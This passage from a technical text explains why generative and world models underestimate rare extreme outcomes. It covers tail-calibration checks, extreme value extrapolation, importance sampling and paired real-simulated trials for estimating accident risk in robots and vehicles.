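Most generators turn random noise $Z$ into an outcome $G(Z)$ with a function whose slope never exceeds some constant $L$, the Lipschitz constant from the earlier discussion of separated modes. Jaini and colleagues proved in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) that such a function cannot turn light-tailed noise into a heavy-tailed outcome. The proof is short. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the expected value of $e^{\lambda|X|}$ is infinite for every $\lambda>0$, however small. Because the slope is at most $L$, the outcome can be no further from zero than $|G(0)|+L|Z|$, so

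$$\mathbb E\left[e^{\lambda|G(Z)|}\right]\le e^{\lambda|G(0)|}\;\mathbb E\left[e^{\lambda L|Z|}\right]$$

For light-tailed noise, the right-hand side is finite when $\lambda$ is small enough, so the outcome has a light tail too.

Gaussian noise gives a stronger result. *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) explains that the probability that any single output variable exceeds its mean by $r$ is at most $e^{-r^2/2L^2}$, however many noise variables the generator uses. Uniform noise cannot produce heavy tails either, because a function of limited slope turns bounded noise into bounded outcomes. In *Pareto GAN* (2021), a GAN with uniform noise was trained on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which have very heavy tails, but every sample it generated was between −15 and 15. A single standard Cauchy distribution has 4% of its probability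 outside that range.

The theorem requires a fixed slope, and a generator with a steep enough slope can match a heavy tail for some distance. For the Student-t distribution from the comparison with the Gaussian, a generator with one Gaussian noise variable needs an average slope of about 3 to reproduce the tail out to 10 standard deviations, a slope of 5 out to 20, and a slope of 20 out to 100. *Financial Tail Risk* extends the limit to diffusion samplers, but their slopes multiply over many passes and can become enormous. The shortage of extreme examples is probably a bigger obstacle for them than the theorem.

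### What average scores cannot detect

A better score on held-out data is weak evidence that a model predicts the tail more accurately. Suppose a car's overrun past the stop line follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 m in 99% of stops. In the other 1%, it follows a heavy-tailed distribution with the same mean, in which the probability of exceeding $x$ metres is $(1+x/2)^{-3}$. A model that uses the exponential distribution for every stop puts the probability of an overrun above 20 m at 2 in a billion. The true probability is 7.5 in a million, over 3,000 times higher. Yet the model's expected CRPS is only 0.0000009 m worse than the best possible value of about 0.5 m.

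Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that every proper scoring rule has this weakness. Let $G$ be the true distribution and $F$ any distribution with a heavier tail, and write $\bar S(A,B)$ for the expected score of forecast $A$ when the outcomes come from $B$. Mix a small share $\lambda$ of $F$ into $G$ to get the forecast $F_\lambda=(1-\lambda)G+\lambda F$. If the outcomes came from $F_\lambda$, a proper score would rate $F_\lambda$ at least as good as $G$. Writing out both expected scores and rearranging gives

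$$\bar S(F_\lambda,G)-\bar S(G,G)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left[\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\right]$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero with $\lambda$. But the mixture has the heavier tail for every $\lambda$ above zero, because far enough out almost all of its probability comes from $F$. A forecast with the wrong kind of tail can therefore have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. The proof assumes that the expected scores are finite.

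The theorem still applies when the score gives extreme outcomes more weight, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that it also applies when several scores are combined. However, the theorem concerns how the tail behaves in the limit, and a risk assessment often needs a less extreme measure. Brehmer and Strokorb note that a high quantile is better suited to scoring, and so is CVaR if the forecaster also reports the quantile where the worst cases begin.

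Scoring only the cases in which something extreme happened rewards alarmism, because a forecaster who always predicts disaster is right in every one of them. Even a perfect forecast of the average looks too low when judged this way. *Beyond the record* (2026), a study of AI weather forecasts, takes this result from Lerch and colleagues (2017). Suppose daily temperature forecasts vary around the seasonal average with a standard deviation of 5 K, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2 K. On days that turn out 16 K warmer than average, the forecasts are 2.2 K too low on average, because such days usually combine a warm forecast with an error in the same direction. A forecaster who added 2.2 K to every forecast would look unbiased on those days but would be 2.2 K too warm on average over all days.

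### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues test the tail directly by splitting the probability of an extreme outcome into two factors:

$$\Pr(Y>t+x)=\Pr(Y>t)\times\Pr(Y>t+x\mid Y>t)$$

The first factor is how often the outcome exceeds a high threshold $t$, and the second is how large the excess is when it does. Each has its own check. For forecasts $F_1,\dots,F_n$, where $F_i(t)$ is the predicted probability of an outcome of at most $t$, and observed outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the *occurrence ratio* is

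$$\frac{\text{number of cases with }y_i>t}{\sum_i\left(1-F_i(t)\right)}$$

The denominator is the number of exceedances that the model predicted. A ratio above 1 means that the model predicts too few of them.

For severity, the test calculates an *excess PIT* for each case that exceeded the threshold:

$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}$$

This is the probability integral transform, restricted to the part of the forecast above $t$. A value of 0.9 means that 90% of the predicted futures beyond the threshold were less extreme than the actual outcome. If the model predicts severity correctly, the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

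The table shows the results of both checks on 50,000 recorded stops, of which 500 overran by more than 2 m. The true probability that an excess is larger than $x$ metres is $1/(1+x)^2$. The third forecast uses an exponential distribution with the same mean, 1 m.

| Forecast | Predicted overruns above 2 m | Occurrence ratio | Excess PIT below 0.5 | Excess PIT above 0.99 | Predicted probability of more than 12 m |
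|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 1.0 | 250 | 5 | 83 in a million |
| Too few overruns | 100 | 5.0 | 250 | 5 | 17 in a million |
| Tail too light | 500 | 1.0 | 326 | 16 | 0.5 in a million |
| Too many overruns | 2,500 | 0.2 | 250 | 5 | 413 in a million |

The light-tailed forecast has a perfect occurrence ratio but the largest error in the last column. The excess PIT shows this error because too many excesses fall near the bottom or top of the model's predicted distribution.

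A model can also get the frequency of extremes right on average but assign high risk to the wrong situations. In an example from Allen and colleagues, outcomes follow exponential distributions whose scale varies from case to case, and the forecaster draws each scale at random from the right distribution. The occurrence ratio is exactly 1 at every threshold. But extreme outcomes come mostly from large-scale cases, which the forecaster did not identify, so at high thresholds nearly every excess PIT is close to 1. Subtler versions of this error can show up when the cases are grouped by what was known at the start and both checks are repeated in each group.

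Allen and colleagues applied the method to 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 European stations. They corrected the output of a physical weather model in two ways, one assuming a logistic distribution and the other a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavy tail. The logistic version scored about 1% better on CRPS, so it would have won an ordinary comparison. But its tail was far too light, and it failed both checks decisively at 10 mm and 15 mm of rain.

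The GEV version did much better, but statistical tests still detected errors in severity at 5 mm and 10 mm, and a marginal error in occurrence at 15 mm. The tests probably overstate the evidence against it, because they treat all cases as independent even though neighbouring stations often get rain from the same storm.

For a world model, the outcome should be a single measure of harm for the whole rollout, such as the speed at impact. Allen and colleagues leave joint extremes of several variables to later work. The model also has to produce enough rollouts beyond the threshold $t$. If 10 of 1,000 rollouts of a situation exceed $t$, the excess PIT can be estimated only in steps of a tenth, and if none do, Allen and colleagues define it as 1.

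A higher threshold is closer to the outcomes of interest but leaves fewer cases. The standard error of the occurrence ratio is about 4% with 500 observed exceedances and 25% with 16.

### Heavy-tailed noise

If Gaussian noise leads to light tails, an obvious remedy is to use heavy-tailed noise. Among diffusion models, DLPM uses *stable* noise, whose tail probability falls as a power of the distance from the centre, and t-EDM uses Student-t noise.

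Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, found that the benefit can disappear in training. They divide a diffusion model's error into two parts. The starting error arises because the sampler starts from pure noise, although the noised training data still contain a trace of the original data. The training error comes from what the network failed to learn. Let $T$ be the length of the noising process. In their bounds, the starting error falls as $e^{-cT}$ for DLPM, where $c$ is a positive constant, but only as $1/\sqrt T$ for the Gaussian model. However, DLPM's training error grows in proportion to $T$, because small errors accumulate over the steps, while the Gaussian model's does not. With limited data, lengthening the process can therefore add more training error to DLPM than it removes in starting error.

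These bounds rest on different assumptions, so they do not show that either model is better. The faster start also comes from how DLPM shrinks the data as it adds noise, which a Gaussian model can do too.

The experiments are more persuasive. Cherkaoui and colleagues trained both heavy-tailed models and several Gaussian ones on up to 25,000 examples of each dataset. They also ran the heavy-tailed samplers with every network parameter set to zero, so nothing in the output was learned. On artificial heavy-tailed data with 150 variables, the trained t-EDM barely differed from this control, so most of its tail came from the noise and the sampler. Someone who checked only how often extremes occurred could wrongly conclude that the model had learned them. The Gaussian models were competitive up to the 99th percentile on every dataset, and on the artificial data they were more accurate than the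 heavy-tailed models even at the 99.99th.

Both heavy-tailed models did learn something useful about the tail of the wildfire-size dataset, which has only one variable. This suggests that the difficulty is partly in learning many variables from few examples. Each final model was trained only once, and the networks were small, so the results do not rule out a benefit for large models with more data.

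Heavy-tailed noise did not help with rare kinds of outcome either. On a set of images in which the largest class had ten times as many examples as the smallest, an ordinary diffusion model recovered 56% of the rare classes' share. Two models that use heavy-tailed noise, DLPM and t-EDM, recovered 11% and 6%.

Before changing the noise, an engineer should check whether the tail is still heavy within each kind of situation. As with residuals, pooling situations can create a heavy tail that no single situation has. In that case, a model that accounts for the situation needs only light-tailed noise.

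### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory offers a formula for the part of the tail that the recordings do not reach. For a broad class of distributions, the excess over a high threshold $t$ approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

$$\Pr(Y>t+x\mid Y>t)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ determines the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines the kind of tail. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavy tail, zero gives an exponential one, and a negative $\xi$ means the outcome has a maximum.

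Suppose 300 of 10,000 recorded stops overran by more than 2 m. In the simplest heavy-tailed case, the probability of overrunning by more than $r$ metres is $0.03\,(r/2)^{-\alpha}$. The *Hill estimator* of $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the average of $\ln(r/2)$ over the 300 overruns. If that average is 0.25, then $\alpha$ is 4, and the probability of exceeding 20 m is $0.03\times10^{-4}$, or 3 in a million, which is too small to estimate by counting overruns in 10,000 stops. The estimate of $\alpha$ has a standard error of about $4/\sqrt{300}=0.23$, so the 95% range for this probability is 1 to 8.5 in a million.

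That range is valid only if the same formula holds all the way to 20 m. The formula would not hold that far if the short overruns came from late braking and the long ones from oil on the road. Suppose one stop in 10,000 is on oil, and half of those overrun by more than 20 m. The true probability is then at least 50 in a million, well outside the range, and 37% of datasets of this size would contain no stops on oil.

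*An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (Gupta and Deo, 2026) extends the method to many variables. It describes each extreme outcome by its distance from the origin and its direction. A standard generative model learns the directions from cases beyond a moderate threshold, where examples are still plentiful, and the Pareto formula supplies the distances. The paper proves that the relative error of the resulting probabilities goes to zero as events become rarer, if the data are heavy-tailed with a stable pattern and the model has learned the directions perfectly.

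Gupta and Deo warn that the method may fail if different mechanisms dominate at different levels, as with the oil. They recommend checking that the estimates stay stable as the threshold rises. This check can reveal a change of mechanism within the recorded range but not beyond it.

Extreme starting situations raise a similar problem. A model with many recordings at 50 km/h may have almost none at 150 km/h, so it has little basis for predictions at that speed. *Beyond Linear Diffusions* (Dharmakeerthi, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of extreme value theory for this case. After rescaling the condition and the outcome, the method assumes that the outcome at an extreme condition $x$ is $a(x)+b(x)Z$, where $a$ and $b$ are simple functions and $Z$ has the same distribution at every extreme $x$. The diffusion model then has to learn only the distribution of $Z$, which hardly changes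 where data are scarce. On two artificial datasets and one financial one, the method captured outcomes under extreme conditions much better than a standard diffusion model did. Because the method assumes that the trend continues, it would miss a speed above which the tyres lose their grip.

### Correcting a trained model

*Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) applies the same idea to samples from a trained model, without retraining it. The method has three steps.

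1. **Detect.** Find a threshold $u$ beyond which distance and direction are roughly independent, in both the recorded data and the generated samples.
2. **Model.** Fit a Pareto tail to the distances beyond $u$ in each set. This gives the shares beyond the threshold, $\pi_P$ for the recordings and $\pi_Q$ for the model, and the exponents $\alpha_P$ and $\alpha_Q$.
3. **Repair.** Move each generated sample beyond $u$ outwards along its own direction, to the distance that is equally rare in the recordings:

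$$r\;\mapsto\;u\left(\frac{\pi_P}{\pi_Q}\right)^{1/\alpha_P}\left(\frac ru\right)^{\alpha_Q/\alpha_P}$$

Suppose 1% of the recorded values and 1% of the generated values lie beyond 10 m, with a tail exponent of 2 in the recordings and 4 in the model. The correction moves a generated value of 20 m to $10\times2^{4/2}=40$ m. Before correction, the model exceeds 20 m with probability $0.01\times2^{-4}$, or 0.06%, the same as the probability that the recordings exceed 40 m. The correction phases in just above the threshold and never moves a sample inwards, so it cannot fix a tail that is too heavy.

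With 5,000 recorded and 5,000 generated samples, the repair substantially improved the tails of Gaussian diffusion models on artificial data and on hourly rainfall at 150 locations. But it made the far tail of wildfire sizes too heavy, because their true distribution was not quite Pareto.

The method was not designed for world models and has three limits when applied to them. It leaves the direction of every sample unchanged, so if the model never generates two cars overrunning together, the corrected samples won't include that case either. It corrects the distribution over the whole dataset, so a world model would need a separate fit for each kind of situation, with hundreds of extreme cases in each. Stretching the positions in a single frame could also make a rollout physically impossible, so it is safer to apply the correction to a final measure of harm than to the states leading up to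 it.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to average over the accidents of training. Instead of drawing all samples from the final version of a model, they draw equal numbers from 20 versions saved at intervals late in the same training run. If the versions' tail errors have a shared part $b$ and a varying part with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is proportional to

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K_{\text{eff}}}$$

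plus sampling error, where $K_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of versions with effectively independent errors. Averaging reduces only the second term. If every version omits the same danger, the average omits it too.

They measured the error in estimates of the worst 5% of trading results, using 1,000 samples for each estimate. For a diffusion model, averaging across saved versions cut the error from 7.7% to 3.7% on artificial data and from 22% to 11% on market data. Averaging hardly helped two GANs. One GAN's saved versions all had nearly the same errors, and the other's tended to be wrong in the same direction.

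Estimating the same figures directly from historical data gave errors of 3.4% and 11%, so the improved diffusion model did no better at this level. The worst 5% is also not very rare, so these results are weak evidence for how the method performs on accidents as rare as one in 100,000. The method is still worth trying because it needs only saved versions of the model, not retraining. Each rollout of a world model should use one version throughout, for the same reason that it should keep to one network of an ensemble. Comparing the versions' accident rates also shows how much a risk figure depends on when training stopped.

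### Learned weather models and record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasting is the best test of whether learned models can predict events beyond their training data, because forecasters have decades of global records and strong physical models for comparison. Physical equations don't change when the weather passes a historical record, but a learned model has no training examples beyond that point. *Beyond the record* reports that the first global assessment of AI forecasts of record-breaking weather concluded that AI models have this structural limit.

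Later evidence is mixed. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compared three AI models, Aurora, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with a physical model, each producing a single forecast. The physical model missed the smallest share of heat, cold and wind records, but it predicted heat records 1.52 times as often as they occurred. All three AI models predicted too few records of every kind. On a squared-error measure that emphasises extremes, false alarms accounted for 65–86% of the physical model's error, depending on the type of record, while the AI models' errors came mostly from misses. A comparison based only on days when a record was broken would have counted the physical model's hits and ignored its false alarms.

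*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) compared ensembles instead and found the opposite ranking for heat. On record-breaking days, the AI ensembles' average forecast was off by 1.4 to 2.9 K, depending on lead time, compared with 2.8 to 4.1 K for the European weather centre's physical ensemble. The AI ensembles' range also included the record more often. These errors in kelvin were measured only on record days, so they could favour a model that is always too warm, and the paper acknowledges that they are not a proper score. However, the AI ensembles also did better on proper scores.

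The two studies are compatible. A model that issues a single forecast and is trained to minimise average error tends towards the middle of the possible outcomes. If a record has a 30% chance of being broken, the middle outcome is below it, so such a model will usually predict no new record. An ensemble can predict a new record in 30% of its members. The apparent failure of AI models on records may come partly from using a single forecast, as well as from an inability to extrapolate.

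Much of the AI models' advantage on record heat was over an uncorrected physical ensemble. After a simple statistical correction known as EMOS, the ensemble performed about as well as the AI models. For single forecasts, *Beyond the record* cites contrary evidence that the AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than the physical one, after both were recalibrated in the same way.

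These results show that a learned model can predict some events more extreme than any it has seen in a given place. They are much weaker evidence that a model can do the same for road accidents. Temperatures have fairly light tails and change smoothly, so a new heat record usually exceeds the old one by a few degrees at most. A temperature that breaks the record in one city may also be ordinary in another, which gives a global model relevant examples. A car that hits oil behaves differently from one that brakes slightly late, so recordings of late braking do not show how a car behaves on oil, no matter how many cities they come from.

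## Turning model rollouts into a risk estimate

The warehouse robot at the loading dock seldom meets oil, so recordings of ordinary deliveries say little about its risk of going over the edge. An estimate of that risk has to combine a tested world model with evidence from outside it. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the harmful event, the horizon, the policy and the operating conditions, such as a fall within the 80 time steps of one delivery.
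2. Freeze the model version and sampler settings that passed the tests of outcome frequencies (the kind CaliBench and PAWBench run) and of tail calibration.
3. Draw starting situations in the proportions in which they occur in use, or record how the proportions differ.
4. Run the rollouts, count the ones that contain the event, and calculate the range that chance allows.
5. Correct the result with real trials.
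6. Make an allowance for situations that the model does not know.

Steps 1 to 4 estimate the risk inside the model, and more computation can make that estimate arbitrarily precise. Steps 5 and 6 address the real risk and usually change the figure more.

### How many rollouts

If the model's accident probability is $p$, then $n$ independent rollouts contain no accident with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives $p\approx-\ln(0.05)/n\approx3/n$, which is the 95% upper limit on $p$ after $n$ rollouts without an accident. A thousand accident-free rollouts therefore show only that the model's risk is probably below 0.3%.

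The same rule applies to real tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. The evidence for this is weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still pass the test 37% of the time. The 95% upper confidence limit is three failures per million miles. The paper adds that the test no longer supports this conclusion if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

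Once accidents appear, the relative standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, or one divided by the square root of the number of accidents. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 accidents.

| Risk per rollout | Clean rollouts needed to bring the limit down to it | Rollouts for 10% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

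A million rollouts of 80 steps take two weeks with Greenbury and colleagues' CRPS-trained ensemble, which takes 15 milliseconds per step, and about 20 months with their flow-matching model, which takes 650 milliseconds per step.

Both rules assume that each rollout is an independent draw from the conditions of use, so they don't hold for repeated rollouts from one starting point. Suppose 1% of situations are icy, 10% of rollouts from icy situations end in an accident, and no other rollouts do. The overall risk is 0.1%. An engineer who runs 100 rollouts from each of 50 situations has a 61% chance of picking no icy situations. The 5,000 accident-free rollouts then give an upper limit of 0.06%, which is below the true risk. Running one rollout from each of 5,000 situations takes the same computation and almost always produces at least one accident.

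### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes accidents more common in the rollouts and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a rollout $x$ under normal conditions and $q(x)$ is its probability under the altered ones, the estimate is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{harm in }x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the rollout contains the harm and 0 otherwise. A rollout that the altered conditions make 500 times as likely counts for a five-hundredth as much, so the estimate is right on average.

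Suppose the dock floor is oily on 1 delivery in 1,000, and the robot falls in 4% of the model's rollouts on oil and in none on a clean floor. The model's overall risk is then 4 in 100,000, and estimating it with 10% precision would take 2.5 million ordinary rollouts. If the engineer instead puts oil in half of the rollouts, each fall gets a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$. About 100 of 5,000 rollouts contain a fall, so the estimate is $100\times0.002/5{,}000$, which is again 4 in 100,000. This gives the same precision with a five-hundredth of the computation.

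If $q$ leaves out a way of coming to harm, the estimate omits that risk but still looks precise. For example, if the altered rollouts contain plenty of oil but no brake faults, the sum doesn't include falls from brake faults. Very unequal weights also make the estimate unreliable, especially when the engineer alters the noise at every step and the ratios multiply. The engineer can check for this by calculating the effective number of harmful rollouts, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is each one's weight. If one of 200 falls carries 90% of the total weight, that number is 1.2.

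Many engineers bias their simulations to find failures but don't measure how often those failures happen. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial truck planner in a simulator while another vehicle cut in ahead, adding noise to the position at which the truck perceived that vehicle. The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary runs, which puts its collision rate below about 0.15%. An adversary that learned to choose dangerous noise caused collisions in 95% of 300 runs. A diffusion model trained repeatedly on the most dangerous noise caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied than the adversary's and required noise that was more likely to occur.

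Neither 95% nor 3% is an accident rate, because the searches selected the noise. Even a correctly weighted estimate would describe a sensor that only just meets its specification, because Warner and colleagues based their noise distribution on an assumed limit on sensor error, not on measurements. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) separates the two tasks in the same way and proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a finite number of samples.

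### A rare scene and its frequency

We can only calculate the weight of 0.002 if we know that 1 in 1,000 deliveries encounters an oily floor. A world model that can generate an oily floor on request does not give us that frequency.

The clearest example is the Waymo World Model, a driving simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. According to Waymo (2026), it generates matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can control the car's actions, the road layout and other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. The announcement gives no frequencies for such events, and The Decoder noted that it included no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

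Scenes like these can help estimate the probability of harm *given* an elephant, if the generated elephant behaves like a real one. The overall risk is a sum over hazards:

$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_h P(\text{hazard }h)\;P(\text{harm}\mid h)$$

An engineer can't learn the first factor, how often cars meet an elephant, by generating 1,000 scenes with elephants in them. That rate has to come from driving records, insurance claims or similar evidence. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously by then, so if they had never met a particular hazard, its rate would probably be below 1.5 per 100 million miles.

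Generated scenes are useful for finding faults even without estimates of how often those scenes would occur. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand in the generated video. The team rebuilt its scenarios with real props and saw the predicted unsafe behaviour again.

### How errors in the model add up

Suppose that in every state, and for every action, the model's transition distribution is within total variation distance $e$ of the true one. Imagine running the model and the real system side by side from the same start, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. While they are in the same state, they move to different states with probability at most $e$ per step. The probability that they have separated within $H$ steps is therefore at most

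$$1-(1-e)^H\le He$$

and no event can differ in probability by more than that. With $e=0.001$ and $H=80$, the bound is 8%. A modelled risk of 1 in 10,000 is then compatible with any true risk from zero to about 8%.

Tightening the bound is not practical. To guarantee the 80-step risk to within 1 in 100,000, $e$ would have to be about 1 in 8 million. Berend and Kontorovich's bound implies that even confirming an $e$ of 0.001 in a single situation with six possible outcomes would take about six million real repetitions.

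The worst case can happen, for example if the robot has a 0.1% chance of sliding over the edge at each step and the model assigns this no probability. Over 80 steps, the true risk is then 7.7% and the modelled risk is zero. But an equally large error in the reflections on the floor would count the same in total variation distance, so an engineer learns more from testing the harmful event directly. If the model's only error is in the chance of sliding over the edge, and its estimate of that chance is within a factor of two at every step, the total risk is also within a factor of two.

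### Correcting the estimate with real trials

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. The engineer runs the model from the starting situation of each real trial, and from many other situations as well:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's result for situation $x$, $Y_i$ is the real result, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $N$ is the number of situations that have only a model result. The second average measures and removes the model's bias.

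In the earlier test on an oiled floor, the real robot crossed the painted line in 20 of 200 runs. Suppose 8 of the 200 matching rollouts cross the line, 7 of them in cases where the real robot also crossed, and that 4% of 10,000 further rollouts cross. The corrected rate is $4\%+(20-8)/200=10\%$. The real runs alone also give 10%, but with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points instead of 3.6. Matching the smaller margin without the model would take about 268 real runs, so using the model reduces the number needed by about a quarter.

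Savings of that size are realistic. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up and place about 120 objects, and rebuilt each trial in a physics simulator. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and a correlation of 0.72 between their scores, the correction saved over 25% of the real trials for one policy. It saved over 20% for another policy, which had a correlation of 0.59. When they left out one starting position, the correlation for the second policy dropped to about zero and the simulations gave no benefit.

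Badithela and colleagues used a physics simulator and left learned video models to future work, but the formula works with any predictor. For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions, because one run of a stochastic policy predicts another poorly. With a world model, $f(x)$ should likewise be the fraction of many rollouts in which the event occurs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same paired correction to simulated scenes built from images of real ones.

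For driving, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, scale the simulated results to suit the correlation $\rho$ between simulation and reality. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

One study estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, using 138 real drives paired with simulations and 781 further simulations. The estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, probably because the simulator reconstructed recorded drives and the same policy was driving in both. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the gain in precision was negligible. Badithela and colleagues warn that confidence intervals from this kind of method can be too narrow when there are few pairs. The intervals from their own method remain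 valid with any number of pairs.

Neither method can directly measure the rate of a rare accident. Luo and colleagues estimate averages and leave tail risk to later work. If 138 real drives contain no accident, no number of simulations can rule out a real accident rate of 2%, because the model may be missing whatever causes the accidents. Pairs are useful for events common enough to appear in them, such as near misses or staged hazards.

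For the robot, this means estimating the two factors separately. The paired runs put the chance of a fall on oil between 6.4% and 13.6%. Suppose inspectors found oil in 10 of 10,000 floor checks, which puts the rate of oil between 0.48 and 1.84 per 1,000 checks. Multiplying the central values gives a risk of 10 in 100,000, which is 2.5 times the model's own figure. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a range of 3 to 25 in 100,000, with at least 90% confidence.

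A fixed safety factor can't replace these trials, because some models overestimate how well robots perform and others underestimate it. Like most of the robot models described earlier, both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* made tasks easier than they are. However, *Physical AI* reports that another model, Ctrl-World, underestimates robots' performance. The error can also depend on the policy. The trend line for the baseline model in *DreamTrue* implies that a policy that succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 18% of the time, but one that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. A correction measured on the better policy would therefore be too small for the worse one.

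### When the estimate also chose the plan

A planner that picks the safest-looking of many plans tends to pick one that was lucky in the simulation. Suppose 100 plans each have a true risk of 1%, and the planner tests each with 100 rollouts. The chance that a plan has no failures is $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$, so about 37 plans look safe. The planner chooses one of these and reports zero failures, although the plan's true risk is still 1%.

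With more candidates, even the upper limit becomes too low. If 1,000 plans each have a risk of 5%, about six of them get through 100 rollouts without a failure. For a single plan chosen in advance, that result would give an upper limit of 3%. One remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance by the number of plans, which raises the limit to $\ln(1{,}000/0.05)/100=9.9\%$. Running new rollouts for only the chosen plan, with new random seeds, is usually better.

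New rollouts don't help if the planner chose a plan because the model overrates it, since the model will repeat the error. Suppose 1% of candidate plans are dangerous, but the model rates them above all the others. A planner that compares 100 candidates will then choose a dangerous plan 63% of the time, because that is how often the candidates include at least one.

A world model's predicted values can fail to distinguish successful actions from failing ones. In the released robot model that Xu and colleagues tested, a random successful action got a higher predicted value than a random failing one only 49% of the time, averaged over four groups of tasks. A planner using these values would do no better than chance. After fine-tuning on verified failures, the figure was 74% on the group of tasks that supplied the failures and 61% on average across the four groups. The chosen plan therefore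 needs real trials, or at least a check with a model trained on different data.

### Allowing for what the model does not know

Researchers usually measure a world model's epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. Many planners treat this disagreement as a risk and avoid actions that lead to it. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested that practice in July 2026 with a simulated robot crossing a 10-metre arena among 8 fixed and 4 moving obstacles. The planner compared 50 action sequences at a time, adding a penalty to the cost of each. Only the type and weight of the penalty changed between tests.

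| Penalty | Collisions, low weight | Collisions, high weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| Disagreement of the ensemble | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past episodes | 16% | 14% |
| Short time to collision | 12% | 11% |
| Short distance to the nearest obstacle | 4% | 1% |

Wang explains that the networks disagreed where data was sparse or the sensors were ambiguous, which was mostly not where the robot hit things. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was below 0.15. Avoiding unpredictable areas pushed the robot into predictable ones, including narrow gaps beside obstacles.

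With 200 episodes per test, the rise from 26% to 34% could be partly chance, but the results rule out any large benefit from the penalty. They come from one simulated task and an ensemble of three networks. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot sees only part of its surroundings and harm has a sharp boundary. The model is still useful for planning, since the planner did well with the hazard distances in the last row, which the model predicted along each candidate path. The planner did badly when it used the model's confidence instead.

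Disagreement is better suited to showing where a risk figure doesn't apply. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model on 200 control tasks and found that its errors concentrated where training data was thin. Three signals that need no labels tracked those errors: how much a predicted frame changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it, how much the prediction changes between denoising steps, and how much it varies between random seeds. Variation between seeds needs care in risk work because it also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

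A *latent safety filter* acts on such a signal while the robot is working. It uses the world model to estimate how close the robot would come to failure after a proposed action, even if it acted as safely as possible afterwards. If the robot would come too close, the filter replaces the action with a safer one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how this can fail outside the training data. In its example, the world model simulated a car driving into a forbidden area that the training images never showed, and the next predicted frames put the car somewhere safe. The paper's filter, UNISafe, therefore also counts high disagreement as a failure.

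UNISafe sets the threshold by *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to give a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution. The score of each held-out trajectory is a high quantile of its disagreement over time. For an error rate $\alpha$ and $N$ trajectories, the threshold is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$-th lowest score. With 99 trajectories and an $\alpha$ of 5%, it is the 95th lowest. A new trajectory from the same source then scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 95%.

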